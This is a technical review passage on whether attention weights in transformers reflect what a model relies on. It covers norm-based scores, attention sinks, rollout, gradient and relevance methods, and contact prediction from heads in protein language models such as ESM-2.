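*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why large language models sometimes use a word that their instructions tell them to avoid. When the model was choosing its next word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 if the model then used it and 0.012 if the model avoided it. The phrase "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Attention therefore did not indicate whether the model would obey.

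*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text in 36 matched cases. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. Attention followed how surprising the wording was. The study is small, and both studies averaged over all heads, the second in just one layer, so averaging could have hidden a single head that made the difference.

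## Scores computed from attention weights and the faults they correct

Attention weights fail these tests partly because of three faults that can be corrected. A weight doesn't include the size of the vector it multiplies, it belongs to a single layer, and it is positive whether the position supports or opposes the prediction. Researchers have proposed a corrected score for each fault, though a score that corrects one often keeps another. Most of these scores need little more computation than the original attention map, and they usually agree better with measured reliance than raw weights do.

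### Including what a position passes on

Suppose a head gives residue 1 a weight of 0.7 and residue 2 a weight of 0.3. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2.0, the vectors they contribute have lengths of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. The attention map highlights residue 1, although residue 2 contributes a vector more than eight times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose using these lengths as the score:

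$$s_{ij}=\lVert a_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert=a_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert,\qquad f(x_j)=(x_jW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector. The matrix $W^O$ converts the head's result into an update for the receiving position. The score includes $W^O$ because it can shrink or discard parts of a value vector. In the earlier toy example with lysine, glycine and glutamate, this kind of score would correctly rank glycine first.

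Kobayashi and colleagues tested the score on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the lengths $\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$ had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean, so the correction was moderate for most words. It was much larger for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. This token received very high weights but had short vectors, and its rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector length also seems to reduce the influence of common words in BERT, since rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights hardly depended on frequency (0.06).

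In a German–English translation model, the norm-based scores also matched reference word alignments better than the attention weights did. This supports their plausibility more than their faithfulness, because the model may not use the same alignment as a human translator.

A long vector has no effect if later layers don't respond to its direction. Two long vectors can also cancel, so that both positions get high scores although their joint effect is zero. The vectors may also share a component that is the same at every position. If all residues passed on the same vector $c$, the head's output would be $c$ whatever the weights were, but the scores would still reproduce the attention map. Subtracting the average vector before measuring the lengths would remove this shared component.

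For AlphaFold2's row attention, the score should include the gate, for example as $\lVert(g_i\odot a_{ij}v_j)W^O\rVert$. A gate close to zero would then give a low score even where the attention weight is high. The score for invariant point attention would need further terms, because that layer also passes on pair vectors and points in space.

### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention while passing on little information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes the same pattern in Llama 2, where the first few tokens received far more attention than the rest in most layers. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a common explanation is that softmax makes each position's attention weights sum to one, even when nothing relevant is available.

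Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved this explanation for one simple task. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position. If an ordinary position gave a noticeable share of its attention to other ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output near zero. But the model needs those same value vectors to compute the average at the trigger. In a single-layer model, ordinary positions must therefore give nearly all their attention to the start token, which has no content to pass on. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer.

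The result depends on the weights adding up to one. Ran-Milo shows that attention with ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task without a sink. Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. Similarly, one head in the language model Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. A protein model could have a head that attends from a cysteine to its partner, and for every other residue that head's attention would still have to go somewhere.

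Other recent work attributes sinks to the vectors themselves. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer in which the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large and almost the same for every input, and it attributes sinks to these "massive activations" rather than to softmax. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) proposes an explanation for how the large vector arises. Later tokens average many value vectors, which evens out their entries, while the first token keeps its larger variance and activates unusually strong neurons in the feedforward network. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, whose weights needn't sum to one, greatly reduced the sinks.

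However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations and sinks stopped occurring together when the network normalised its vectors at a different point. Massive activations therefore can't fully explain sinks. The accounts may be compatible, since softmax could create the need for a sink while the unusual vector makes one token easy for the heads to find.

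*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes first-token sinks to causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Ran-Milo's proof also assumes a causal mask. ESM-2 has none, so neither argument applies to it directly. BERT has no causal mask either but still has a sink, so the softmax explanation is the most likely to carry over to ESM-2.

There is some direct evidence from protein language models. *Pre-training Protein Language Models with Label-Agnostic Binding Pairs* (2020) describes a model whose second layer attended mostly to the start token and third layer to a mixture of the start and end tokens. This pattern weakened in higher layers and with further training on a specific task. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that the start token in ESM-2 and the end token in Ankh,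 another protein model, tend to have much longer vectors than the residues. The researchers had to correct their geometric analysis because it had originally included these tokens. Neither finding proves that the tokens are sinks. A head's matrices can still turn a long vector into a short value vector, so the norm-based score would be a better test.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, measured attention to the boundary tokens in two newer models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, as one of several features for grouping heads. None of the three groups they found in ESM-3 was defined by this feature. But they grouped only the 149 of 1,152 heads that consistently helped the model complete repeated segments, which probably excluded heads that mostly attend to a sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in language models, removing the heads that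 attend most to the start token had little effect.

This means trimmed attention maps can mislead. If a head in ESM-2 puts 95% of a residue's attention on the start token, VizFold removes that token's column and may still draw arcs for the remaining 5%, even though the head may contribute almost nothing at that residue. Running the model without the start token might not help. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) suggests that in recent language models, doing so mainly weakens the sink in early layers. In a protein model, the first residue could then become the sink and look important in every map.

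AlphaFold2 may need sinks less because its gates can also switch a head off. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in language models with gated attention.

### Following attention through the layers

A map from a late layer shows which vectors a residue draws on, but those vectors already contain information from other residues. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace this information back to the input with a method called attention rollout. To account for the residual connections, rollout averages each attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, then multiplies the results from the last layer to the first:

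$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \mathrm{rollout}=A_LA_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Here is a protein of two residues in a network with two layers:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5825&0.4175\\0.32&0.68\end{pmatrix}$$

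Residue 1's attention weight on residue 2 is only 0.1 in the last layer, but residue 2's share is 0.4175 after rollout. Each entry of the product is a sum over paths through the network, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains. In one path, information moves from residue 2 to residue 1 in the first layer and stays there in the second, which contributes 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. In the other, it stays at residue 2 in the first layer and moves to residue 1 in the second, which contributes 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. The last layer's attention map misses the first path, which accounts for most of the total.

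Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow between two positions. The capacity of a path is its smallest weight. In the example, the two paths from residue 1 to residue 2 can carry 0.4 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45. The corresponding total from residue 1 back to its own input is 0.65. The two totals add to more than one because the method computes each maximum separately. The computation for flow grows with the fourth power of the sequence length, compared with the square for rollout.

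For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a symbol for "unknown" and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between this change and each score, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
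| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both methods were far better than raw attention in the upper layers. But raw attention in the first layer did almost as well as either method at its best, so reading the first map would have been enough for this model. The results were much worse for DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that classified film reviews. In its last layer, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the small model. Gradients are an imperfect reference, but this drop makes rollout's success on the verb task weak support for using it on a large protein model.

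Rollout still ignores the value vectors, so sinks can distort it badly. Suppose every residue gives half its attention to the start and end tokens in each layer, and those tokens attend only to themselves. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity, which leaves a quarter of each residue's row on the two tokens. After the 36 layers of ESM-2, only $0.75^{36}$, or 0.003%, of every residue's information would be attributed to residues, and the rest to tokens that may pass on almost nothing.

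Rollout also tends to distinguish less between residues as networks get deeper. If a network repeated the two layers of the example, the two rows of the rollout matrix would differ by less than 0.02 after six layers. After 48 layers, both rows would be about (0.434, 0.566), so rollout would give the same scores for residue 1 as for residue 2. Real networks mix information more slowly if their heads attend mainly to nearby residues, but the differences between rows still tend to shrink with depth.

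Rollout also leaves out the feedforward networks. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, avoided much of this difficulty by using a model with no feedforward networks or normalisation between its attention layers, which let them interpret the stack as a chain of probabilistic steps. The model classified simulated arrangements of electrons almost as well as a conventional transformer. However, it had only two attention blocks, and no comparable change is possible in an already trained AlphaFold2.

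### Why rollout is incomplete in an Evoformer

In ESM-2, information moves between residues only through attention, so rollout at least follows the right connections. In an Evoformer, information also moves through the pair representation, which rollout's chain of residue-by-residue matrices does not include.

Suppose a mutation at residue 95 changes the pair vector for residues 18 and 95. Triangle multiplication can pass this change to the pair vector for residues 18 and 40. In the next block, that vector changes the attention bias for the same pair, which increases the attention weight from residue 18 to residue 40. Rollout does not trace how that weight was computed, so it assigns the effect to residue 40 even though the change began at residue 95. The altered pair vector can also pass directly to the structure module, and rollout does not capture that path.

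Extending attention rollout to the pair representation would be difficult, because the outer product mean and triangle multiplication have no attention weights to multiply. A rollout over the first row of the alignment would also miss the information that row receives from related sequences through column attention.

A rollout over the attention between residues in Boltz-1's Pairformer would leave out all computation on the pair representation, including the triangle operations. In ESMFold, a rollout over the language model would stop before the folding trunk.

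### Adding a sign and a target

Attention weights and rollout give the same scores whichever output a researcher wants to explain. A researcher asking which residues bring residues 30 and 120 together in the predicted structure gets the same map as one asking which residues keep 18 and 95 apart. A raw map also can't show whether a residue works for or against the result.

The gradient of the chosen output with respect to an attention weight shows whether a slightly larger weight would raise or lower that output. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a score that includes this information. Suppose one residue has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of −0.5, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 2. Their scores are −0.3 and 0.4. The raw attention map ranks the first residue higher, although slightly more attention to it would reduce the output.

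Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use gradients to correct rollout. For each layer $l$, they compute

$$\bar A_l=I+\mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_l\odot R_l)^+\big],\qquad C=\bar A_L\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1$$

where $\nabla A_l$ contains the gradients for the chosen output and $R_l$ is a relevance score for every attention weight. They calculate $R_l$ by passing the output backwards through the network. The plus sign means that negative products become zero, and the method then averages over the heads. In a classifier, the row of $C$ for the token that feeds the classification gives the final scores. A structure predictor has no such token, so a researcher would have to choose a single number as the output, such as one predicted distance, and decide which rows to read.

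Chefer and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed earlier methods on images and text, and the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) agrees that it outperformed attention-only baselines. But in some of their tests, Chefer and colleagues measured plausibility, comparing highlighted image areas with the object's outline and highlighted text with passages that people had marked as the reason for a decision. Their tests that removed parts of images are better evidence of faithfulness.

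Setting negative products to zero also limits the final map to residues that support the prediction. A map of what brings two residues together would omit a residue that keeps them apart. A gradient can also be zero for a residue that matters, as in the earlier example where either of two residues was enough.

### Testing the sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a test of whether an attribution score has the right sign. They remove the part of the input with the largest absolute score. The model's confidence in its original answer should then fall if the score was positive and rise if it was negative. Any other change counts as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the part, so the outcome depends less on how the model reacts to one kind of unusual input.

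They also split the product of weight and gradient into parts to find out which part helped. The table shows the share of violations.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

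When a model answered questions about images, removing the item with the highest attention weight made it more confident in 40% of cases. Multiplying the weights by the gradient nearly eliminated this error. The size of the gradient helped even without its sign, probably because items with a large influence on the model's chosen answer usually support it. Norm-based scores did about as badly as raw weights, which is unsurprising because a norm is never negative.

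Liu and colleagues found that these errors barely affected comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Those measures remove or keep many items at once, so one item with the wrong sign makes little difference. The violation test has the opposite weakness because it examines only the highest-scoring item. If that item is redundant, the change in confidence may be tiny and its direction mostly random.

More layers generally led to more violations, and weight × gradient did worse in transformers than in simpler attention models. Structure predictors are deeper than any model in the test, so the 2% figure for Yelp reviews cannot be applied to AlphaFold.

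### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the inputs of the last layer, then divides those shares among the inputs of the layer before, and so on back to the original sequence. The shares should add up to the same total at each step. Where a layer adds up its inputs, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. Attention also multiplies computed quantities, and how to divide a product is less obvious.

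*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, to show that attribution can depend on the order of calculation even when the function is the same. A common rule gives each factor of a multiplication half the relevance. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the result by 24 in either order.

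The same thing happened in trained networks. You et al. built two small image classifiers without softmax that computed the same function in different orders. Relevance scores from AttnLRP, which splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two classifiers.

They then compared several methods on BERT, using the effect of leaving out one token at a time as the reference. As a second test, they computed two deletion curves, one deleting the least relevant tokens first and the other the most relevant first, and took the difference. A larger difference means a better ranking. CP-LRP, the last method in the table, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors.

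| Method | Stanford reviews: correlation | Stanford reviews: difference | IMDb: correlation | IMDb: difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out one token | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Rollout had almost no correlation with the reference, which fits its poor result on DistilBERT. CP-LRP's lead on the Stanford reviews suggests that passing relevance back through softmax introduces errors. In further tests, most of these errors occurred in the middle and late layers. For example, if the scores before softmax are large but similar, a local approximation can miss how much removing one token would change the weights.

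On the IMDb reviews, both relevance methods ranked tokens about twice as well as the reference did when many tokens were removed. Long reviews repeat their message, and leaving out one word at a time doesn't detect this repetition. A low correlation with this reference therefore does not prove that a method is unfaithful. However, Integrated Gradients did poorly on both measures.

That result doesn't settle how well Integrated Gradients works on proteins, because in the allergen study by Yao and colleagues, masking the residues it ranked highest did more damage than masking random ones. *Insights into the inner workings of transformer models for protein function prediction* (Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff, 2024) extended the method to representations inside the network, including those of individual heads. Its models predicted what a protein does, such as which reaction an enzyme catalyses.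 In some heads, the attributions matched known features such as active sites and membrane-spanning stretches significantly better than chance across many proteins. Unlike an attention map, these scores concern a particular predicted function, but their agreement with known features shows only that they are plausible.

Relevance propagation could follow the routes through an Evoformer that rollout misses, since it doesn't need an attention weight for every connection. But the rules that worked best on BERT may not suit AlphaFold2. The pair bias affects row attention only by changing the weights, so a method that treats the weights as constants would assign no relevance to the bias. Splitting the relevance between the weights and the values they multiply would avoid this, but the scores would then depend on arbitrary rules for products. Products also occur in the outer product mean and in triangle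 multiplication. Errors could accumulate over the 48 blocks, and only tests that alter the protein could show whether the final ranking is still useful.

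## What attention heads in protein language models show about structure

The strongest evidence for interpreting attention maps comes from protein language models. These networks train on sequences alone, yet some of their heads give their largest weights to pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein. Averaging ten such heads can predict contacts better than mutating every residue in turn. It is less clear whether the models rely on these heads, or on the residues the heads highlight.

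### Heads that follow contacts and binding sites

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, examined five protein language models. For each head, they took the attention weights above 0.3 and counted how many linked two residues that are in contact and at least six positions apart in the chain. In the best head of ProtBert-BFD, 63.2% of these weights fell on contacts, although only 1.3% of all residue pairs are contacts. The best heads of the other four models ranged from 44.5% to 58.5%. The heads that matched contacts most closely were in the deepest layers.

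Other heads focused on binding sites, the residues that attach to other molecules. Binding sites make up 4.8% of positions, but 22 heads in the model ProtAlbert directed more than half of their strong weights to them. In a third model, TapeBert, one head directed 64% of its strong weights to residues that cells modify chemically after making the protein, which are only 0.8% of positions. The same head directed 49% to binding sites, so it may follow a property that both kinds of residue share, possibly conservation. Vig and colleagues suggest that binding sites, which change little in evolution, help the model identify the kind of protein and so fill in residues elsewhere.

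These differences are too large to be chance, even for the best of several hundred heads, and Vig and colleagues also compared the results with randomly shuffled weights. But the percentages describe only the weights above 0.3, which are a small part of each map. Each row of weights adds up to one, so at most three can exceed 0.3, and a head that spreads its attention widely may have none. The 63.2% is the share of these strong weights that fall on contacts, so it doesn't measure how many of the protein's contacts the head finds. The 1.3% baseline is also easy to beat, because it includes pairs far apart in the chain, where contacts are rarer. A head that always attended about ten positions away would probably beat it without using any information about the structure, though it would hardly reach 63%.

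Binding-site heads are harder to interpret than contact heads because a position that many residues attend to looks like an attention sink. Vig and colleagues excluded special tokens for this reason, but they counted only attention weights, so a highlighted residue could still have a short value vector and pass on little information. They call their analyses "purely associative" and don't claim to explain the models' predictions.

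### Why attention might resemble couplings

The probability model from the first section, with preferences $h_i$ and couplings $e_{ij}$, is known as a Potts model. It scores amino acid $a$ at position $i$, given the rest of the sequence, as

$$h_i(a)+\sum_j e_{ij}(a,A_j)$$

An attention head also adds up contributions from all the other positions. Suppose its weights depend only on the positions and not on which amino acids are there. If $w(a,b)$ is the amount by which a value vector for amino acid $b$ raises the score for $a$, then the head adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\,w(a,A_j)$ to that score. Several heads of this kind together give the couplings

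$$e_{ij}(a,b)=\sum_h a^{h}_{ij}\,w^{h}(a,b)$$

The attention map then shows which positions are coupled, and $w$ shows which amino acids go together. In *Single Layers of Attention Suffice to Predict Protein Contacts*, Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues built a factored attention layer on this principle, which becomes a Potts model in the limit. In such a layer, a high attention weight would be close to a faithful score of reliance on residue $j$, because the output depends on that residue only through $a_{ij}$ and $w$. A real protein language model has dozens of layers, and its weights change with the sequence, so the argument explains why heads might follow contacts but doesn't guarantee that their weights mean what they would in the single layer.

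The training goals are similar too. Gremlin, a standard program for fitting Potts models, hides one position of an aligned sequence at a time and learns to predict it from the others. A protein language model hides several positions at once and works on unaligned sequences from all families. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* that the second task generalises the first.

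### A regression over 660 heads

Rao and colleagues used ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2 with 33 layers of 20 heads. They made each of its 660 attention maps symmetric, since contacts have no direction, and then trained a logistic regression that takes the 660 values for a pair of residues and predicts whether the two are in contact. A penalty pushed the coefficients of unhelpful heads to zero, which left 102 heads. They trained the regression on only 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842.

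The table gives the share of true contacts among the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs for a protein of $L$ residues. It counts only long-range pairs, which are at least 24 positions apart in the sequence and are the most informative about the overall fold.

| Source of the scores | True contacts |
| --- | --- |
| Best single head | 38.1% |
| Average of the best 5 heads | 45.2% |
| Average of the best 10 heads | 49.4% |
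| Regression trained on 20 known structures | 53.3% |
| Regression trained on 20 alignments, no structures | 51.3% |
| Gremlin, sequences from ESM-1b's training data | 43.1% |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 52.2% |

Rao and colleagues also fitted the regression without structures, by running Gremlin on 20 alignments and labelling its strongest couplings as contacts. It did almost as well as the regression fitted with structures, which supports their view that the regression only locates information the model already has. The result also suggests that the selected heads follow covariation, and that they follow contacts because residues in contact covary. Some of the apparent errors fit this explanation too. In one protein, a group of contacts that had seemed wrongly predicted were between two copies of the chain.

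High attention between two residues can be evidence against a contact. In the regression, one head had a strongly positive coefficient for pairs three to five positions apart and a strongly negative one for long-range pairs. Anyone who looked at this head's attention map without the regression would misread its high long-range weights as evidence of contacts.

Rao and colleagues also found that contact precision rose during training as the model got better at predicting hidden amino acids. Contact-like attention that helps with the predictions would produce this pattern, but so would heads that merely reflect knowledge the model uses elsewhere.

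### Average product correction

Before the regression, Rao and colleagues applied average product correction (APC) to every map, a step borrowed from covariation analysis. Some positions score highly with every other position, for example because they vary a lot. APC subtracts the score that a pair would have if it depended only on how high each of its two positions scores in general:

$$m'_{ij}=m_{ij}-\frac{\sum_k m_{ik}\,\sum_k m_{kj}}{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}}$$

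For example, adding a head's attention map for a 50-residue protein to its transpose gives a symmetric map. Each row of the original map adds up to 1, so the entries of the symmetric map add up to 100. Here, residue 7 receives attention from nearly every residue and its row adds up to 10, while the rows of residues 12, 30 and 41 add up to 2 each.

| Pair | Score | Expected from the rows | After APC |
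| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 30 | 0.25 | 10 × 2 / 100 = 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 12 and 41 | 0.15 | 2 × 2 / 100 = 0.04 | 0.11 |

The second pair now ranks first. This makes sense for finding contacts, because residue 7 can't touch the whole protein. But APC also removes the pattern used to find the binding-site heads, in which a single residue receives attention from across the protein. If the model did rely on residue 7 for its predictions throughout the chain, APC would hide that. The corrected map also no longer contains the weights by which the network multiplied its value vectors.

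### The categorical Jacobian, step by step

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, took a different route to the same contacts and measured how the model's output responds to substitutions. For every position, a protein language model produces 20 raw scores, one per amino acid, which it then converts to probabilities. The method first runs the original sequence $x$ and saves these scores. It then replaces the residue at position $i$ with amino acid $b$, runs the model again and records the change in the score for amino acid $a$ at position $j$:

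$$J_{ib,ja}=f_{ja}\big(x^{\,i\to b}\big)-f_{ja}(x)$$

Repeating this for all 19 alternatives at all 191 positions of 6KWC takes 3,629 runs plus the original one. The result is a table of about 14.6 million numbers, with a 20 × 20 block for each pair of positions. To turn it into a contact map, Zhang and colleagues subtract averages, make the table symmetric, reduce each block to the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and then apply APC.

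In a Potts model, the same procedure recovers the couplings. Replacing residue $i$ changes only one term in the score at position $j$, so the difference is $e_{ji}(a,b)-e_{ji}(a,x_i)$. The second term doesn't depend on the substituted amino acid $b$, and subtracting averages removes it. For a language model, the table can therefore be read as a set of couplings specific to this sequence.

The substitution has to be complete. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the input only slightly towards another amino acid, ESM-2's output hardly changed and the predicted contacts were worse. This is a reason to be wary of plain gradients in such models, because a gradient measures the effect of such small changes.

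On 1,431 proteins, 80% of the top $L/2$ long-range pairs from the Jacobian of ESM-2's 3-billion-parameter version were contacts, compared with 67% for a linear model fitted to alignments. Residues within 10 ångströms of each other counted as contacts, a looser limit than the usual 8. A supervised contact predictor that uses ESM-2's attention maps did best, at 87%. So even in the study that introduced the Jacobian, attention maps gave more accurate contact predictions, though the predictor needed some labelled structures for training.

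The Jacobian is a better measure of reliance than an attention map because it records how the output changes when a residue is changed. But that output is the model's amino-acid predictions, not a structure. Like any scan of single substitutions, the Jacobian can also miss residues that provide redundant information. The last steps of the calculation adjust it to predict contacts. Making the table symmetric mixes the effect of residue 30 on residue 120 with the effect in the other direction, and APC shrinks the scores of residues that influence predictions throughout the protein. The table before these corrections is therefore a better guide to which residues the model relies on.

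### Contacts from pairs of motifs

Zhang and colleagues considered three ways a model given only one sequence might predict contacts: it could have learned the physics of folding, it could store a separate set of couplings for each protein family, or it could store couplings between short sequence motifs and reuse them across families.

Shortened proteins provided evidence that structure predictors have not learned the physics of folding. Cells can produce a variant of a protein, called an isoform, that lacks a stretch of the chain. Zhang and colleagues collected 18 isoforms with a stretch missing from the middle of a folded domain. One, a variant of the oxygen-storing protein myoglobin, lacks two helices. ESMFold, AlphaFold2 and OmegaFold all placed its remaining residues within about 1 ångström of their positions in the complete protein, leaving a patch of water-repelling residues exposed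 where the missing helices would be. A real chain would be unlikely to keep that shape, although nobody had experimental structures of these isoforms to check this.

To test whether ESM-2 recognises whole protein families or local motifs, Zhang and colleagues masked all of a protein except two 11-residue segments that touch when it folds. They then revealed more residues on the outer sides of the segments until the predicted contact reappeared. For segments with centres 15 positions apart, half of the pairs recovered their contacts with about 16 revealed residues on each side. Pairs 50 to 100 positions apart needed 22, and those further apart needed 30. Revealing neighbouring residues was about 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing residues at random, so ESM-2 seems to recognise the two local motifs without the rest of the protein. Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that it has also learned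 complete folds, because a long enough stretch might identify the whole protein.

The predicted contacts often recovered abruptly as more neighbouring residues were revealed. In the starch-binding protein SusD, two helices centred on residues 225 and 421 touch. ESM-2 predicted no contact between them with 13 neighbours revealed on each side, but predicted the full contact with 14. In 64% to 82% of the segment pairs that recovered, a single step of one more residue on each side restored over half of the contact signal.

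In an attention map, a bright cell for residues 225 and 421 shows where the model places a contact, but the prediction also needs the surrounding residues that make the two motifs recognisable. The fourteenth neighbour was decisive in this experiment, yet that cell does not identify it. This neighbour might not matter if the whole sequence were visible, because other residues could then identify the motif just as well.

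A rough calculation by Zhang and colleagues shows how storing motifs would reduce the number of parameters a model needs. Storing couplings between all pairs of positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion parameters. Keeping only about four interactions per position would reduce this to 4 billion, close to the 3 billion at which ESM-2's improvement levels off. Sharing motifs between families would reduce it further.

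### Ten heads against 3,630 runs

In the preprint *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) argues that the Jacobian's many runs, about 19 per residue, are unnecessary. Thorstenson instead ranks all heads by how well their maps predict long-range contacts in ten proteins of known structure. For a new protein, the method runs the model once and averages the maps of the ten best heads, without fitting a coefficient for each. For ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, this cut the median time per protein from 30 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

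The main test used 29 proteins with no close relative in the model's training data. The table shows the share of the top $L/2$ long-range pairs that are contacts.

| Model | Best single head | Average of ten heads | Jacobian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 39.6% | 45.9% | 36.9% |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 34.7% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| ProtT5-XL | 35.4% | 41.8% | 35.9% |
| ESM-1b | 34.0% | 34.8% | 28.9% |

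ProtT5-XL lacks the output scores that the Jacobian needs, so for this model Thorstenson measured how far each residue's internal vector moved after a substitution. The ten heads did better than perturbation in every model, by 9 percentage points for the smaller ESM-2. But all four rows use the same 29 proteins, so they are much weaker evidence than four separate tests. The heads also did better on 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, except in the smallest model, an ESM-2 with 8 million parameters.

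The result depended mostly on which heads were chosen. Averaging all 660 heads of ESM-2 gave only 16.3%, and averaging every head in the last 30% of layers gave 30.3%. Choosing heads takes very few labelled proteins, since ten heads picked with three proteins were nearly the same as ten picked with fifty. Bhattacharya and colleagues had earlier found a similar concentration in ProtBert-BFD, where, according to Thorstenson, 6 of 480 heads carried most of the contact signal. In ESM-2, the top-ranked head overall was the best one for only 45% of the proteins, so a researcher who always plots the same head will often miss a better one.

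A regression like the one by Rao and colleagues, fitted with labels from 50 proteins, reached 45.7%, no different from the plain average. Thorstenson says Rao and colleagues found that the average beats the regression, but they reported 49.4% for the average and 53.3% for the regression. The evidence that the plain average does as well as the regression therefore comes only from these 29 proteins.

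The method failed on ProGen2-xlarge and ProGen2-large, two models that generate proteins from left to right and let each position attend only to earlier ones. In the larger model, the best head found 19.3% of contacts correctly, the ten-head average 11.2% and the perturbation method 5.6%. The smaller model did worse. Training with context from both sides of a residue may make heads follow contacts, but the two models belong to one family and differ from the others in several ways, so Thorstenson doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

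### How much comes from familiar proteins

On the 200 proteins from the earlier benchmark, the ten heads of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored 76.2% and the Jacobian scored 73.3%. On the 29 filtered proteins, their scores were 30 and 36 points lower, respectively. The Jacobian clearly outperformed the best single head on the earlier benchmark but had no lead over it on the filtered proteins.

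The filtered proteins came from CAMEO, an ongoing test of structure predictors on newly released structures. Thorstenson started with 553 proteins released from September 2022 on, after the cutoff for ESM-2's training data, and removed those with a close match in a current sequence database (at least 50% identical over at least 80% of their length). Although the structures were new, most of the proteins had such a match, and only 56 remained. Of these, 39 were long enough, and Thorstenson used 10 to choose the heads and 29 to test them.

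Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on how much training overlap had inflated earlier results, and there are good reasons to think the true figure is lower. Zhang and colleagues included only proteins with more than 1,000 related sequences in their benchmark, whereas the filter tends to keep proteins with few relatives. A model that looks up stored covariation should do worse on proteins with few relatives, even if it has memorised no individual protein. The two sets also define contacts by different atoms, which changes how many pairs count as contacts. On the other hand, the filter compares only sequences, so a protein with a familiar fold but an unfamiliar sequence could pass it.

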